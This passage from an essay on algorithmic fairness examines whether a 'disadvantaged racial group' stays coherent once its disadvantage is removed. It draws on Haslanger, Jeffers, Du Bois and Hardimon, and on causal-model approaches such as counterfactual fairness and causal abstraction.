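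The paradox then affects the researcher's explanation more than the calculation. If she believes that disadvantage is all that separates the races, she cannot explain why column A still divides people into races once the disadvantage is gone. She could say that the column now records people's former status. But if she takes her definition literally and sorts people by their present disadvantage, the gap she measures will move, as it does in the example.

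### Which disadvantage, and when?

A researcher who sorts people by disadvantage may still avoid the problem if the intervention equalises a different disadvantage from the one that defines the groups. The two would be the same if the invented bank defined its disadvantaged group as the applicants it refuses. Whatever rule the bank used, the approval rate would be zero in that group and 100 per cent in the other, so it could never achieve demographic parity.

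Now suppose the bank sorted applicants by wealth and tried to equalise approval rates. A poor applicant who gets a loan is still poor the next day, so the bank could equalise the rates and both groups would still exist. The problem might return later if the loans made some borrowers rich enough to leave the poorer group. A study that followed the bank for ten years would have to account for this, but a test on one year's applications would not.

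The COMPAS dispute is more like the case of wealth. Suppose Northpointe had adjusted the risk scores until Black and white defendants who did not reoffend were equally likely to receive a low score. The change could have spared some Black defendants time in jail. It would not have given Black people in Broward County equal access to jobs or housing, or stopped strangers from attaching stereotypes to them. On the status-based conception, the two groups would therefore still have been distinct races.

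When Abdu and colleagues write of "the very disadvantage", they assume that the disadvantage that defines a group is the same one that an intervention tries to remove. For most single interventions this is only partly true. A lower loan approval rate is one component of low status, and the papers in their sample describe status much more broadly, for example as membership of a dominant group.

The paradox also depends on whether a definition refers to present or past status. A group defined by its history, as in IBM's AI Fairness 360, still meets its definition after a completely successful intervention, so the statement "the historically disadvantaged group now does as well as the other" contains no contradiction.

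If a paper defines the privileged group by a model's present results, no group is privileged once the disparity in those results is removed. But papers with such definitions usually start from groups already marked by a column of labels, so the groups remain and only their ranking disappears. The contradiction arises only if present status is all that makes them separate groups.

Finally, a single system may be unable to change the kind of status at issue. Hanna and colleagues describe race as a structural, institutional and relational phenomenon, and object to treating it as an attribute of individuals. If they are right, a person's racial status depends on how employers, landlords, courts, schools and strangers treat people with the same label. A bank that approves 20 more applicants changes only a small part of that treatment, so it is unlikely to abolish the groups it compares.

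Some systems have a wider reach. If nearly every lender in a country used the same credit score, changing the score could noticeably affect who owns a home and, over a generation, who has wealth. The effects of many separate interventions could also add up. Designers have to take the paradox more seriously the more their intervention can change racial status as a whole. A modest intervention avoids the paradox mainly because it leaves most of the disadvantage in place, so a field that wants to achieve more can't rely much on that defence.

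The contradiction also affects researchers' stated aims, since an aim can be incoherent even if nobody is close to achieving it. The low-status group cannot have the same status as the high-status group if each group has to keep its defining status. But a researcher can usually restate the aim as "Nobody should have a lower status because of a racial label." This is possible because, like the doctor's aim that everyone should be well, it does not require two groups to exist at the end. The difficulty for fairness research is that demographic parity and equal opportunity compare groups, so neither can express the restated aim.

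### Would it help to fix membership by past status?

One reply is that researchers should sort people once, before the intervention, and keep those groups. The ten people would then stay in their original groups even if they succeeded, so the disadvantaged group could not become empty through their success, and the gap could fall to zero. This seems methodologically sound for judging one programme over a few years, and the rules for former English learners have a similar aim.

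The original list is less useful for deciding who needs help now. After the programme, two members of the disadvantaged group have 70, while a member of the other group has 60. A second programme that gave money to everyone on the list would help the two people with 70 but not the poorer person with 60.

Fixed membership also misses people who become disadvantaged later. Suppose the person at 60 loses a job and falls to 30. This person still counts as advantaged, so the average of the originally advantaged group drops from 80 to 74, and the gap narrows from 40 to 34. This looks like progress towards equality, although the only change is that someone has become poor.

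People born after the sorting raise a harder problem, because they have no earlier status of their own. One option is to leave them out, but then the group will shrink as its members die and will be empty in a century or so. The gap will be undefined again, this time even though no one has removed the disadvantage.

Another option is to sort each child by the child's own status. Suppose each of the ten people has one child, whose adult income equals the parent's income after the programme. If researchers sort the children by these incomes, the gap between the groups is 57. This is moving membership again, except that a generation passes between sortings.

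The remaining option is inheritance, where children belong to their parents' group. The gap among the ten children is then 40, the same as among their parents when membership is fixed. But inheritance needs a rule for children whose parents belong to different groups. Under the American "one-drop rule", which Abdu and colleagues discuss, any Black ancestry made a person Black.

The rule for assigning children to a group can quickly change the group's size. Suppose half of a population belongs to the group and people choose partners without regard to membership. If one parent in the group is enough, 75 per cent of the children belong to it, and about 94 per cent of the grandchildren. If both parents have to belong, the figures are 25 per cent and about 6 per cent. Real populations do not pair up at random, so the changes would normally be slower. Past status alone does not determine which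 rule is right.

Inheritance also changes what defines the group. The child of someone who rose to 70 may never have been poor, and belongs to the disadvantaged group only because of a parent's earlier position. After several generations, the group is defined by descent from people who once had low status. No intervention can change that descent, so inheritance avoids the contradiction and lets researchers follow a gap for as long as they like.

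But anyone who accepts this solution has given up the claim that present disadvantage is what distinguishes the groups. So has anyone who relies on recorded labels, appearance or what people call themselves, each of which could serve as a stable criterion, as home language did for Kieffer and Thompson. All of these replies define a racial group by something other than present disadvantage, and whether race really has such a basis is a question about what races are.

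## Is race made of disadvantage, or could it outlast it?

Philosophers disagree about whether races would still exist in a society without racial inequality. Levine, in *what would happen to race in a just world?*, asks readers to imagine that racial bias and all inequality linked to race are gone, and that everyone who owed reparations has paid them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, some scholars find race inconceivable without hierarchy, while others think races could live together as equals. If race is inconceivable without hierarchy, the paradox that Abdu and colleagues pointed out follows from what race is, and more careful wording will not remove it.

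According to two of the main positions, society made races. Political constructionism is the view that races are groups created and defined by social hierarchy. Cultural constructionism is the view that races are also ways of life, which could outlast the hierarchy that produced them. Jeffers (2013) distinguished the two in *The Cultural Theory of Race* and defended the cultural view. A third position defines races by ancestry and appearance alone.

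### Haslanger's definition

In *Gender and Race*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2000) gave the status-based conception of race a precise form. She asked what opponents of racism need the concept for, rather than what people ordinarily mean by "race" or whether the word matches anything in biology. Her answer was that opponents of racism need it to identify and explain lasting inequalities between people of different "color", her word for all the bodily features that people treat as racial, including hair, eye shape and physique.

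On her definition, a group is a race in a given society if its members are all the people, and only the people, who meet three conditions:

1. Others observe or imagine that they have certain bodily features, which people in that society take as evidence of ancestry from some region of the world.
2. The society's background ideology treats these features as a reason for them to hold certain social positions, and those positions are in fact subordinate or privileged.
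3. Meeting the first two conditions plays a part in their systematic subordination or privilege along some dimension, or would do so if they were in that society.

The first condition is about what other people see or imagine, regardless of the person's real ancestry. On this definition, someone with African ancestors whom everybody takes for white is not a member of the Black race. Haslanger accepts that result because she is defining a social position.

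The ideology in the second condition is a set of widely shared beliefs that people seldom state. People may take skin or hair only as a sign of something else, such as a supposed lack of intelligence, which they then use to justify how they treat the group.

The third condition requires the rank to be real and to depend partly on the features. The rank can be economic, political, legal or social, and one of these is enough. A wealthy Black surgeon still meets the condition if the police keep stopping her because of how she looks. The words "or would do so" cover people who live elsewhere. A Black African who has never visited the United States belongs to a race there because of how Americans would treat her if she did.

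In *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, Haslanger (2019) repeats the three conditions but limits the claim to race in the contemporary United States. She explains that to say Martin Luther King was Black is to say that Americans took him to have fairly recent African ancestry and that this gave him a subordinate position in their society.

Rank thus constitutes race, meaning that it is part of what race is rather than a cause of it. But not every statement about race and advantage is true by definition. Haslanger's example is the claim that white Americans do better in education because of their racial privilege. This could be false, since a privileged group might succeed at school for other reasons. Similarly, the definition requires Black Americans to be at some systematic disadvantage, but not that banks approve them for loans less often, so researchers still have to find out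 whether they do.

Other political constructionists define the hierarchy more narrowly. Ludwig explains in *Understanding Race* that the philosopher Charles Mills ties race to white supremacy, a particular system with its own history. Haslanger's conditions can apply to any system that ranks people by presumed ancestry, so Tibetans in China or Chinese people in Indonesia could count as races under her conditions but not under Mills's definition.

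### What would remain without the hierarchy?

In Levine's just world, nobody would meet the third condition, so on Haslanger's definition there would be no races. The same people would still exist, with the same faces and ancestors. Haslanger treats gender the same way. She defines women as people whose presumed female sex puts them in a subordinate position, and she hopes for a day when there are "no more women", though she adds that nobody should aim to do away with females.

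She also considers why the definition should include hierarchy at all. A race could be any group whose social position depends on bodily features, whether or not that position is higher or lower than others. This broader definition would leave room for the good things about belonging to a race, and would supply a word for such groups in a just society. She is persuaded to add a broader definition of gender, which allows for genders without rank. But for race, she thinks a suitable word already exists, and proposes calling groups "ethnicities" if people distinguish them by presumed ancestry and appearance but do not rank them.

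The same group can be a race at one time and an ethnicity at another. Haslanger says that Italians, Germans and the Irish have been races in the United States but are not now. A group can also stop being a separate race without the hierarchy ending. Most Americans with Irish or Italian ancestors now count as white, which on her definition makes them members of a privileged race.

Haslanger's later chapter describes in more detail what might remain. An ethnicity, such as the Hmong or the Koreans, has a shared culture. A race usually combines people from many cultures, whom outsiders treat as one group. Sometimes these people respond by developing a common identity and way of life, as Asian Americans have, and then they also form what the sociologist Yen Le Espiritu calls a pan-ethnicity. A Hmong woman in Laos may never have heard that she is "Asian" and may share few customs with Koreans.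 Americans would still treat her as Asian, so she is Asian in the American racial sense, but she is not part of the Asian American pan-ethnicity.

Haslanger hopes that ethnicities will survive the end of racial ranking, and she thinks many racial identities are valuable responses to that ranking. She does not want people to stop talking about race in the meantime. Going "color blind" would not repair the economic and social harm that racial ranking has done, and she thinks justice requires reparation.

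### Objections to the definition

One objection is that people do not use the word this way. Someone who calls a neighbour white does not usually mean that the neighbour is privileged. The philosopher Jennifer Saul raised this objection, mainly against Haslanger's definitions of "man" and "woman", and Mills repeated it in his comments on Haslanger's work.

In *Race, Intersectionality, and Method*, Haslanger (2013) thinks that race is like monarchy and unlike witchcraft. People once believed that monarchs held their power by divine right. When they later decided that the power rested on custom, they kept the word "monarch" because the people it referred to were still important. People also once believed in witches with supernatural powers. They dropped the category when they gave up that belief, because the supposed witches had nothing significant left in common. Black, white and Asian people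 turned out not to be biological kinds, but the groups still matter greatly in law, politics and everyday life.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who says that race must be biological or nothing, but it is weaker support for including rank in the definition. A king who loses his divine right still has his throne, so it is clear why he is still a king. The comparison does not settle the point in dispute, which is whether Black people would still be Black after losing their low status. Haslanger calls it an open question whether defining such groups by subordination and privilege serves justice best. She believes it does, because it makes present injustice vivid, but says she lacks the empirical research to support this.

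Ludwig argues that definitions based on biology or culture pick out things that accompany racial inequality without causing it, and he cites psychological studies in which people readily mistook correlations for causes. He also cites the sociologist Ann Morning, who found that American university students often described race in terms of food, clothes and the values that parents teach. Morning thought this let them avoid the history of oppression. A definition based on social position, by contrast, directs attention to the neighbourhoods, schools and employers that produce the inequality.

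Ludwig concedes that someone who rejects the political definition can explain inequality just as well with another term, such as "racialized group", for people whom society ranks by supposed race. His argument is therefore about which use of the word "race" misleads the public least. This gives a good reason to prefer Haslanger's definition in some public debates, but it has little bearing on whether any groups would survive equality.

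A further objection, raised by Saul, is that Haslanger's definition excludes women who are not subordinate. Haslanger had already accepted this in 2000. She doubted that there were many such cases, and said that any female who escaped subordination would fall outside the category her project needed.

Haslanger defines men as people whose presumed male sex gives them some privilege. In *Intersectionality and ameliorative analyses of race and gender*, Jones argues that some Indigenous Australian men may have no privilege over anybody, because colonisation destroyed the old basis of male advantage and kept them out of the new one. By Haslanger's definition, they would not be men. Yet Jones thinks that understanding their disadvantage requires describing it as something that happens to them as Indigenous men. Haslanger replied that she saw no problem in saying they were not men in her sense.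 She also asked whether they really lacked all privilege, including at home, for example over who has to clean the toilets.

Both examples concern gender, but Haslanger says that the same replies work for race. The definition of race can cover many successful people, because one kind of disadvantage is enough. But if a Black singer became so famous that nobody in her country treated her worse in any way because of her colour, the third condition would oddly imply that she was no longer Black there, although she and her fans would almost certainly say that she was.

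Mills also objected that race may have existed at certain times without racial subordination, and said historians should settle the question from the evidence. Haslanger agreed that the study of race should be historical, but still recommended defining race in terms of hierarchy in public debate today.

History alone cannot settle the question, because historians need some idea of what would count as a race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about the Jews of thirteenth-century England. Geraldine Heng argues that the English applied a concept of race to them, because the English treated certain differences as fundamental and used them to build a hierarchy. Adam Hochman disagrees, because a Jew could escape the low status by converting to Christianity. He finds the first concept of race in the Spanish statutes on purity of blood, which date from 1449 and placed Christians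 with Jewish ancestors below "old Christians". Both groups had a low status, but for Hochman only the Spanish one was racial, because people inherited it and could not escape it by changing their religion.

Haslanger's definition of race covers privileged groups as well as disadvantaged ones, so it is slightly inaccurate to say that she makes race out of disadvantage. Under her definition, white people are a race because of their high social position. Removing a group's disadvantage therefore ends it as a race only if the group no longer has a rank, high or low. If Black and white Americans exchanged social positions, both would still be races. If Asian Americans became fully equal to white Americans while Black Americans remained below them, all three groups would still be races, since two would have a systematic advantage over the third.

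### Du Bois and races as ways of life

The idea that races might be worth keeping is much older than this debate. In 1897, the historian and sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois wrote *The Conservation of Races* for the newly founded American Negro Academy. He asked whether Black Americans should try to lose their racial identity in order to become fully American, and argued that they should not.

He first argued that physical features do not divide humanity neatly. Skin colour, hair texture and head shape do not vary together, so each would produce a different list of races. He then defined a race as a very large family of people who strive together, partly without meaning to, for certain ideals of life. Its members are "generally of common blood and language, always of common history, traditions and impulses". On this definition, a race must have a shared history but only usually has shared ancestry.

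On this account, subordination did not make Black people a race, so they would still be one if it ended. Du Bois described race prejudice as friction between groups with different aims. He thought that if two races agreed about law, language and religion, and had a satisfactory economic arrangement, they could live on the same street and each pursue its own ideals. He wanted humanity to recognise differences between people but condemn unequal opportunities.

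He was less clear about how long races should last. The creed he proposed for the Academy says that Black Americans have a duty to maintain their racial identity until human brotherhood has become a practical possibility and they have made their contribution to civilisation. This suggests that the duty could end around the time equality arrives. But in the creed's next article he looks forward to the two races developing "side by side in peace and mutual happiness", so a race could continue even if the duty to preserve it expired.

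Jeffers, in *What Counts as a Collective Gift?*, explains that Du Bois wanted races to exchange their different cultural contributions and so advance civilisation together. He also reports that the philosophers Kwame Anthony Appiah and Tommie Shelby have criticised this position as a form of racial essentialism, roughly the belief that each race has a fixed inner nature. In *The Uncompleted Argument*, Appiah writes that Du Bois gradually, but never completely, accepted that races are not biological. There is some evidence for this in Du Bois's 1897 essay, which says that the deeper differences between races go far beyond the physical but are "undoubtedly based on" it.

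According to Khurjekar's summary in *The Philosophy of Race*, Jeffers separates what gave rise to races from what keeps them going. He agrees with Haslanger that European imperialism and colonialism gave rise to them. But he holds that the people whom others placed in these groups then created customs, art and forms of solidarity, which could keep the groups going after the hierarchy had ended. His view therefore does not depend on races having a fixed nature. *Cultural Constructionism*, his chapter in the same book as Haslanger's later one, argues that political constructionism overlooks the importance of this cultural side of race.

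Jeffers thinks such a future is both possible and desirable. In a passage that Haslanger quotes, he calls it "a coherent and admirable goal" for racial groups to remain distinct, respect one another and live as equals. In another, which Levine quotes, he says he personally wants Black people to persist indefinitely as a cultural group.

The first of Haslanger's two main objections is that some races have no common culture to preserve. The people whom Americans call Asian include Bengalis, Japanese, Mongols and Uyghurs, who differ in language and religion and have sometimes fought one another. Levine reports that Jeffers sees real similarities among African cultures that existed before European imperialism. If Jeffers is right, this supports the cultural account of Black people but not of Asians. A cultural constructionist could say that the shared culture belongs only to Asian Americans,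 but that would leave out the woman in Laos, who is Asian by the usual American standard.

Individuals who do not practise the culture are less of a problem. Haslanger points out that a group may need a way of life to be a race even if each person does not need to follow it to belong. Most people who are Jewish by birth remain members of the Jewish people whether or not they observe the religion. Similarly, a Black American who knows little about Black culture could belong to the race through her parents.

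Haslanger's second objection is about membership in cultural groups in a just world. She fears that groups that select members by ancestry and appearance will test their own members for authenticity and be suspicious of outsiders who adopt their way of life. She would prefer cultures that people can join by marriage, conversion or migration, whatever they look like. She acknowledges that her view may be influenced by her own family, which is Black and white, and Jewish and Christian.

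Jeffers and Haslanger disagree partly about words. Much of what Jeffers wants to preserve as a race could survive on Haslanger's account as a pan-ethnicity. The rest of their disagreement is about whether ancestry and appearance should continue to decide who belongs to the group.

### Races as ancestry and appearance

The philosopher Joshua Glasgow argues against both kinds of constructionism by imagining that tomorrow all racial groups had equal power and everyone took part equally in all the world's food, dance and music. In a passage that Levine quotes, Glasgow says we would not then think that Hillary Clinton had lost her whiteness or that the basketball player Jeremy Lin had stopped being Asian. If he is right, the ordinary idea of race does not depend on hierarchy or culture.

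The example is persuasive about the near future, but less so about the distant future. The day after a revolution, people might keep calling the deposed king "the king" out of habit. What people would say about Clinton on the first day of equality may likewise reflect habits formed under the hierarchy. It is harder to guess what people would say after two hundred years in which nobody had gained or lost anything by being white.

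Michael Hardimon's account of race fits Glasgow's example well. In Haslanger's summary of the account, a race is a group of people who differ as a group from others in visible physical features, share an ancestry peculiar to the group, and originate from a distinctive geographic location. Hardimon thinks some groups meet these three conditions. He calls his account minimalist because it leaves out everything else people have believed about races, including beliefs about rank, customs and intelligence.

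Glasgow agrees that the ordinary idea of race is about visible features, but he doubts that any groups fit it. Human appearance varies gradually, without the clear clusters that the idea seems to require, so he has argued that there are no races in the ordinary sense. Haslanger agrees that inherited visible features do not distinguish one race from another. But she thinks that concluding races do not exist would create a problem, because people would then need another explanation for everything that race now seems to explain, from artistic traditions to differences in health.

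This is a serious problem for Hardimon if races need sharp boundaries. If fuzzy boundaries are enough, some cases can still be clear, but society has to decide where one group ends and the next begins, as the changing categories of the American census show.

Ancestry and appearance also explain little about inequality by themselves. Hardimon therefore uses a second term, "socialrace", for groups that are by nature part of a hierarchy, according to Ludwig. Hardimon insists that this is not strictly a concept of race. With both terms, he can say that Black Americans are a race because of their ancestry and appearance, and a subordinate socialrace because of their position in the hierarchy.

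### What happens to the paradox?

These philosophers were not writing about fairness interventions, but the consequences of their definitions for the paradox are fairly clear.

| Account | What makes a group a race | If the hierarchy ended | Could races be equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslanger | Presumed ancestry, with a rank attached to it | No races, though ethnicities could remain | No |
| Jeffers | A political origin, and a culture that can sustain the group | Races could remain as cultural groups | Yes |
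| Hardimon | Appearance, ancestry and place of origin | Races would remain, but socialraces would not | Yes |

On Haslanger's account, Abdu and colleagues are right that removing the disadvantage would remove what distinguishes the groups, provided that the whole ranking was removed. But Haslanger aims to remove that ranking, so the groups would cease to exist if her project succeeded. Whether a society should want this is a separate question. The result could not be called "equality between the races", because there would be no races under complete equality.

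Researchers can still aim for a society in which nobody has a lower status because of a racial label, and they can use Haslanger's vocabulary to define the groups they compare. Her project begins from inequalities between people of different "color", which corresponds to the first of her three conditions. Others could still recognise somebody as having African ancestry after this had stopped affecting her position, so comparing people of different colours could show whether society had reached that aim. Haslanger warns that the boundaries between colours are partly political, so the comparison would not be perfectly neutral.

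Her definition also supports the earlier point that a single bank is unlikely to abolish the groups it compares. The definition requires subordination along only one dimension, so a Black borrower who gets a loan does not stop being Black as long as she is still disadvantaged because of her colour in some other part of life. The contradiction arises only when no systematic difference in rank remains.

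In some places, though, success changes how other people see a person. Haslanger cites research on parts of Latin America where, as the saying goes, "money whitens", and people who gain wealth and education are labeled as whiter. Her original definition does not fit such places well, so she suggests loosening its second condition to consider education and economic status as well as bodily features. With that change, some people would leave the subordinate race by prospering, and the measurement problem from the example with ten incomes would return.

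On Jeffers's account, a fairness intervention can remove the ranking and leave the groups in place, so demographic parity is a coherent goal at every stage. A race could still disappear by losing its culture. If Black Americans gained equality by giving up everything distinctive about their way of life, the group might dissolve, as Du Bois feared when he argued against absorption into white America. But equality would not have required them to give up that way of life.

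In Hardimon's terms, a successful intervention on a large enough scale would abolish socialraces but would not change anyone's ancestry or appearance. A researcher who writes "the disadvantaged racial group" can then mean a race that currently has a low position, just as "the poorer twin" means a person who would still be a twin after becoming rich. The phrase leads to a contradiction only if the researcher also believes, as Haslanger does, that a group without a rank would not be a race.

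Jeffers has said he can imagine racial hierarchy and racial cultures both fading away while race survives as a legal distinction, mainly of interest to bureaucrats. In that world, column A would still sort the bank's applicants into the same groups, but the bank could learn almost nothing else about them from it.

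## Can a causal model remove the disadvantage and leave race in place?

Some fairness researchers try to separate race from disadvantage with a causal model, a set of equations and arrows showing what affects what. Such a model lets them ask what would happen if one thing changed and everything else worked as before. For example, they could ask how often a bank would approve Black applicants if Black and white families were equally wealthy. But that question may not make sense if disadvantage is part of what race is.

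### Why Berkeley admitted fewer women

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain these models with a 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university had admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. The gap vanished within departments, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates than men. Women had applied more often than men to departments with many applicants for each place.

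Two invented departments, which treat men and women alike, can produce the same totals:

| | Easier department (admits 50%) | Harder department (admits 20%) | Total admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 80 apply, 40 get in | 20 apply, 4 get in | 44 |
| 100 women | 50 apply, 25 get in | 50 apply, 10 get in | 35 |

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work made causal diagrams popular, represents the case with three arrows. One runs from sex to department, one from department to admission, and one directly from sex to admission. Leaving chance aside, the arrows stand for two equations:

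Department = f(Sex)

Admission = g(Sex, Department)

Pearl treats the direct effect of sex on admission as intentional discrimination. He isolates it with interventions, which set a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. In his notation, do(Department = maths) sets every applicant's department to maths. This is different from looking at the people who actually applied to maths, who may differ from other applicants. If all applicants had to apply to maths, first with "male" on every form and then with "female", the difference in admissions would be the direct effect of sex in that department.

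In the invented example, the direct effect is zero in both departments, and the whole nine-point gap comes from which departments people apply to. If women chose departments as men do, 44 per cent of them would get in.

That prediction relies on modularity, the assumption that a researcher can change one cause in a model without altering the other mechanisms. Here it means the departments would still admit 50 and 20 per cent after 30 women switched to the easier one. In practice, the easier department might run out of places. A model that included the number of places could account for this. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are concerned with a deeper failure of modularity.

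### One applicant with a different race

In 2017 Kusner and colleagues used causal models to define a rule called counterfactual fairness. As Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, explain, a decision is fair to a person under this rule if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′:

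P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The person's actual group is a, and x is the rest of their file. U stands for background facts that nothing else in the model causes, such as natural ability. A←a′ denotes an intervention that sets the group attribute A to a′. A researcher first estimates U from the person's file, then changes A, and finally recalculates everything that depends on A, including the prediction.

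Kusner and colleagues use the example of a system that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Suppose that, in the causal model, belonging to group 1 lowers a person's exam score by 5 points because of worse schools. A student from group 1 who scored 150 would have scored 155 in group 0. If the exam score is the only thing that differs, a counterfactually fair system has to make the same prediction for a score of 150 from group 1 as for a score of 155 from group 0.

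The intervention in this calculation has to change race alone, and the exam score changes only as a consequence. If race cannot be changed alone, the formula does not specify which imaginary applicant to compare with the real one.

Other researchers keep race the same and change its supposed effects. The clearest attempt to remove the disadvantage this way is in work cited by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, where researchers ask what the effect of race would be if Black people's families and neighbourhoods had the same range of social and economic circumstances as white people's.

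### Parts that look like effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection starts from the difference between causing something and constituting it. When a thrown rock causes a window to break, the rock and the window are separate things, and the throw comes before the break. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, bonded together, constitute a water molecule rather than cause it, so removing a hydrogen atom leaves something that is no longer water. The relation between rank and race is also constitutive on Haslanger's definition.

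Their main example is the category "Catholic". A causal model might include arrows from being Catholic to attending Mass on Sundays and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity would allow an intervention that sent all Catholics to a Jewish service on Saturdays without changing anything else about Catholicism. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is. One person can stop going and still be a Catholic, but if the whole Church gave up Mass, being a Catholic would mean something different.

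Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race are more like Catholicism than like a bodily trait. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Such a policy is irrational and unkind, but it lacks the special wrongness of sex or race discrimination because attached earlobes have no social meaning.

Suppose society encouraged people with attached earlobes to study the humanities rather than mathematics. Having attached earlobes would then also mean being seen as a certain type of person, and rejecting people for their earlobes would be the familiar kind of discrimination. The categories that concern fairness researchers therefore involve a pattern of social treatment, which causal models represent as separate effects.

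If those supposed effects are part of what makes up the category, removing them changes the category, and modularity fails. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example that mathematics is "a male-y thing". If as many women as men applied to study it, being a woman would mean something slightly different. They doubt that Berkeley's treatment of women in that world would help show whether it discriminated in this one. Most of their argument is about sex, but they apply the conclusion to race too.

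The earlobe example is more convincing as an account of why discrimination is wrong than as an account of what a category is. Someone could reply that attached earlobes are the same trait in both societies, and that there is a reason to forbid decisions based on them only in the second. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say a full defence of their view of social categories is beyond the scope of their paper. Their argument is therefore most convincing to readers who already think that race is a social position.

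### The paradox as an equation

Abdu and colleagues did not state their paradox in causal terms, but it has the same structure. Let M be 1 for people with the bodily marks that a society treats as racial, and 0 for everyone else. Let S be 1 if that society puts people with the marks at a disadvantage, and 0 if it does not. A very simple status-based definition of the disadvantaged race is then:

A = M × S

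In the equation, a person has A = 1 only if both M and S are 1, so setting S to 0 makes A equal to 0 for everybody, and demographic parity again has no second group to compare. A typical causal model instead has an arrow from A to S and another from S to the bank's decision. In that model, a researcher can set S to 0 without changing A, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

The equation also creates a problem for counterfactual fairness. Changing A from 1 to 0 requires changing M, S or both, and the instruction A←a′ does not specify which. Imagining an applicant with a different skin colour could lead to a different decision about her loan than imagining a society without racial disadvantage.

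Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to diagram what constitutes a category and then ask how its meaning would change if one of its parts changed. They do not conclude that anyone should preserve the disadvantage. In their view, the fight against discrimination promises to change the meaning of such categories.

All this depends on S belonging in the equation. On Hardimon's account, S does not belong there, so a model can treat disadvantage as an effect of race and remove that disadvantage without changing anyone's race.

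Kasirzadeh and Smart think that counterfactual fairness fits almost no defensible view of race. They argue that people who deny that races exist cannot use race as a variable, and that people who define race in order to fight injustice cannot separate it from that purpose. That leaves the view that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They ask designers to state which view of race they use and why.

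This list omits "thin" constructionism, a position described in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). On this view, society created racial categories and made them important, but a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry. A thin constructionist can change race in a model without believing that race is biologically significant.

### Sticks, perceptions and signals

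Researchers have long run experiments that seem to change race alone. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Since changing the name on a CV does not change anyone's race, researchers need to explain why the result shows an effect of race. Mossé and colleagues discuss three earlier explanations.

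Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", with many parts that a researcher can change one at a time. On this view, racial discrimination occurs if any of the parts causes worse treatment. Kohler-Hausmann (2018) worried that changing a part could also change how it contributes to race. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that floods a city with CVs from people called Jamal. Employers might come to think the name is more common among Black people than before, which would change how names contribute to race. Mossé and colleagues reply that researchers can usually ignore this effect in a small study, but not in a sweeping change of policy.

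That is a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it does not help much with the paradox. A programme to end racial disadvantage would remove one of the largest sticks, and the metaphor gives no way to determine how many sticks a bundle can lose and still be the same bundle.

Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed measuring the effect of perceived race. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, call this the predominant approach in causal research on race and ask what people perceive when they perceive race.

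They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows two audiences a woman who moves her mouth and waves a small stick. The first audience sees the woman with warts and a pointed hat, and takes her for a witch casting a spell. The second sees her with a flat hat and no warts, and takes her for a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. The warts and hat therefore change what the stick means to the audience, though the anthropologist may believe that she has changed only whether they see a witch.

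The same can happen when a prosecutor reads a file. Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant both have no earlier arrests, and the prosecutor knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest. The clean record is then surprising for the Black defendant but ordinary for the white one, so giving them identical records makes them differ in how surprising their records are.

Gaebler and colleagues (2022) found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white people at similar rates when their case files were similar. They concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on charging, but noted that their result did not cover discrimination at earlier stages, such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the stages are less separate than this suggests, because past discrimination helped create what race now means to prosecutors.

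They still think researchers can test for discrimination, provided they state what they take race to be and which treatment they consider fair. But studying perceived race does not remove the paradox, because if people perceive low status as part of race, ending the low status will change what they perceive.

Weinberger (2022) treats a name as a signal of race. An experimenter can change the signal without changing race, just as someone can set off a fire alarm without starting a fire. Mossé and colleagues object that this restores modularity only if everything social about race counts as a signal, including a person's class, university and subordination. Race itself is then little more than appearance and ancestry, so Weinberger's proposal amounts to thin constructionism. The proposal works well for thin constructionists, who did not face the problem to begin with.

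### Crimson, red and race

Mossé and colleagues think both sides have wrongly assumed that race and its parts must appear in the same causal model. They propose using two models instead, one more detailed than the other.

They explain the idea with a bird trained to peck at red objects. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecks because the object is crimson and that it pecks because the object is red. The detailed model distinguishes crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while the simpler model has only red and blue. A rule called an alignment connects the two models by counting crimson and scarlet as red, and cyan and turquoise as blue.

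The alignment is causally consistent if every change in the detailed model has the same effect as the corresponding change in the simpler one. For example, changing an object from crimson to cyan in the detailed model stops the bird from pecking, and so does changing it from red to blue in the simpler model. If the bird pecked only at crimson objects, the alignment would not be causally consistent, because crimson and scarlet would both count as red but have different effects.

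Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so a single model with both colour and shade would violate modularity. Putting them in separate models avoids this problem, because a change in one should correspond to a change in the other.

Mossé and colleagues treat race, like the colour red, as a high-level summary of lower-level features. For race, these might include appearance, ancestry, name, education and social position. The alignment specifies which combinations of features count as which race, and people with different theories of race can specify different alignments. Changing someone's race in the model means changing enough of these features to change the summary.

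A CV is another summary of the same person, which leaves out everything not written on it. The experiment with names measures the effect of race if this equation holds:

Pr(callback | do(Race 1)) − Pr(callback | do(Race 2)) = Pr(callback | do(CV 1)) − Pr(callback | do(CV 2))

In other words, changing the name has to affect the callback rate by as much as changing the person's race would.

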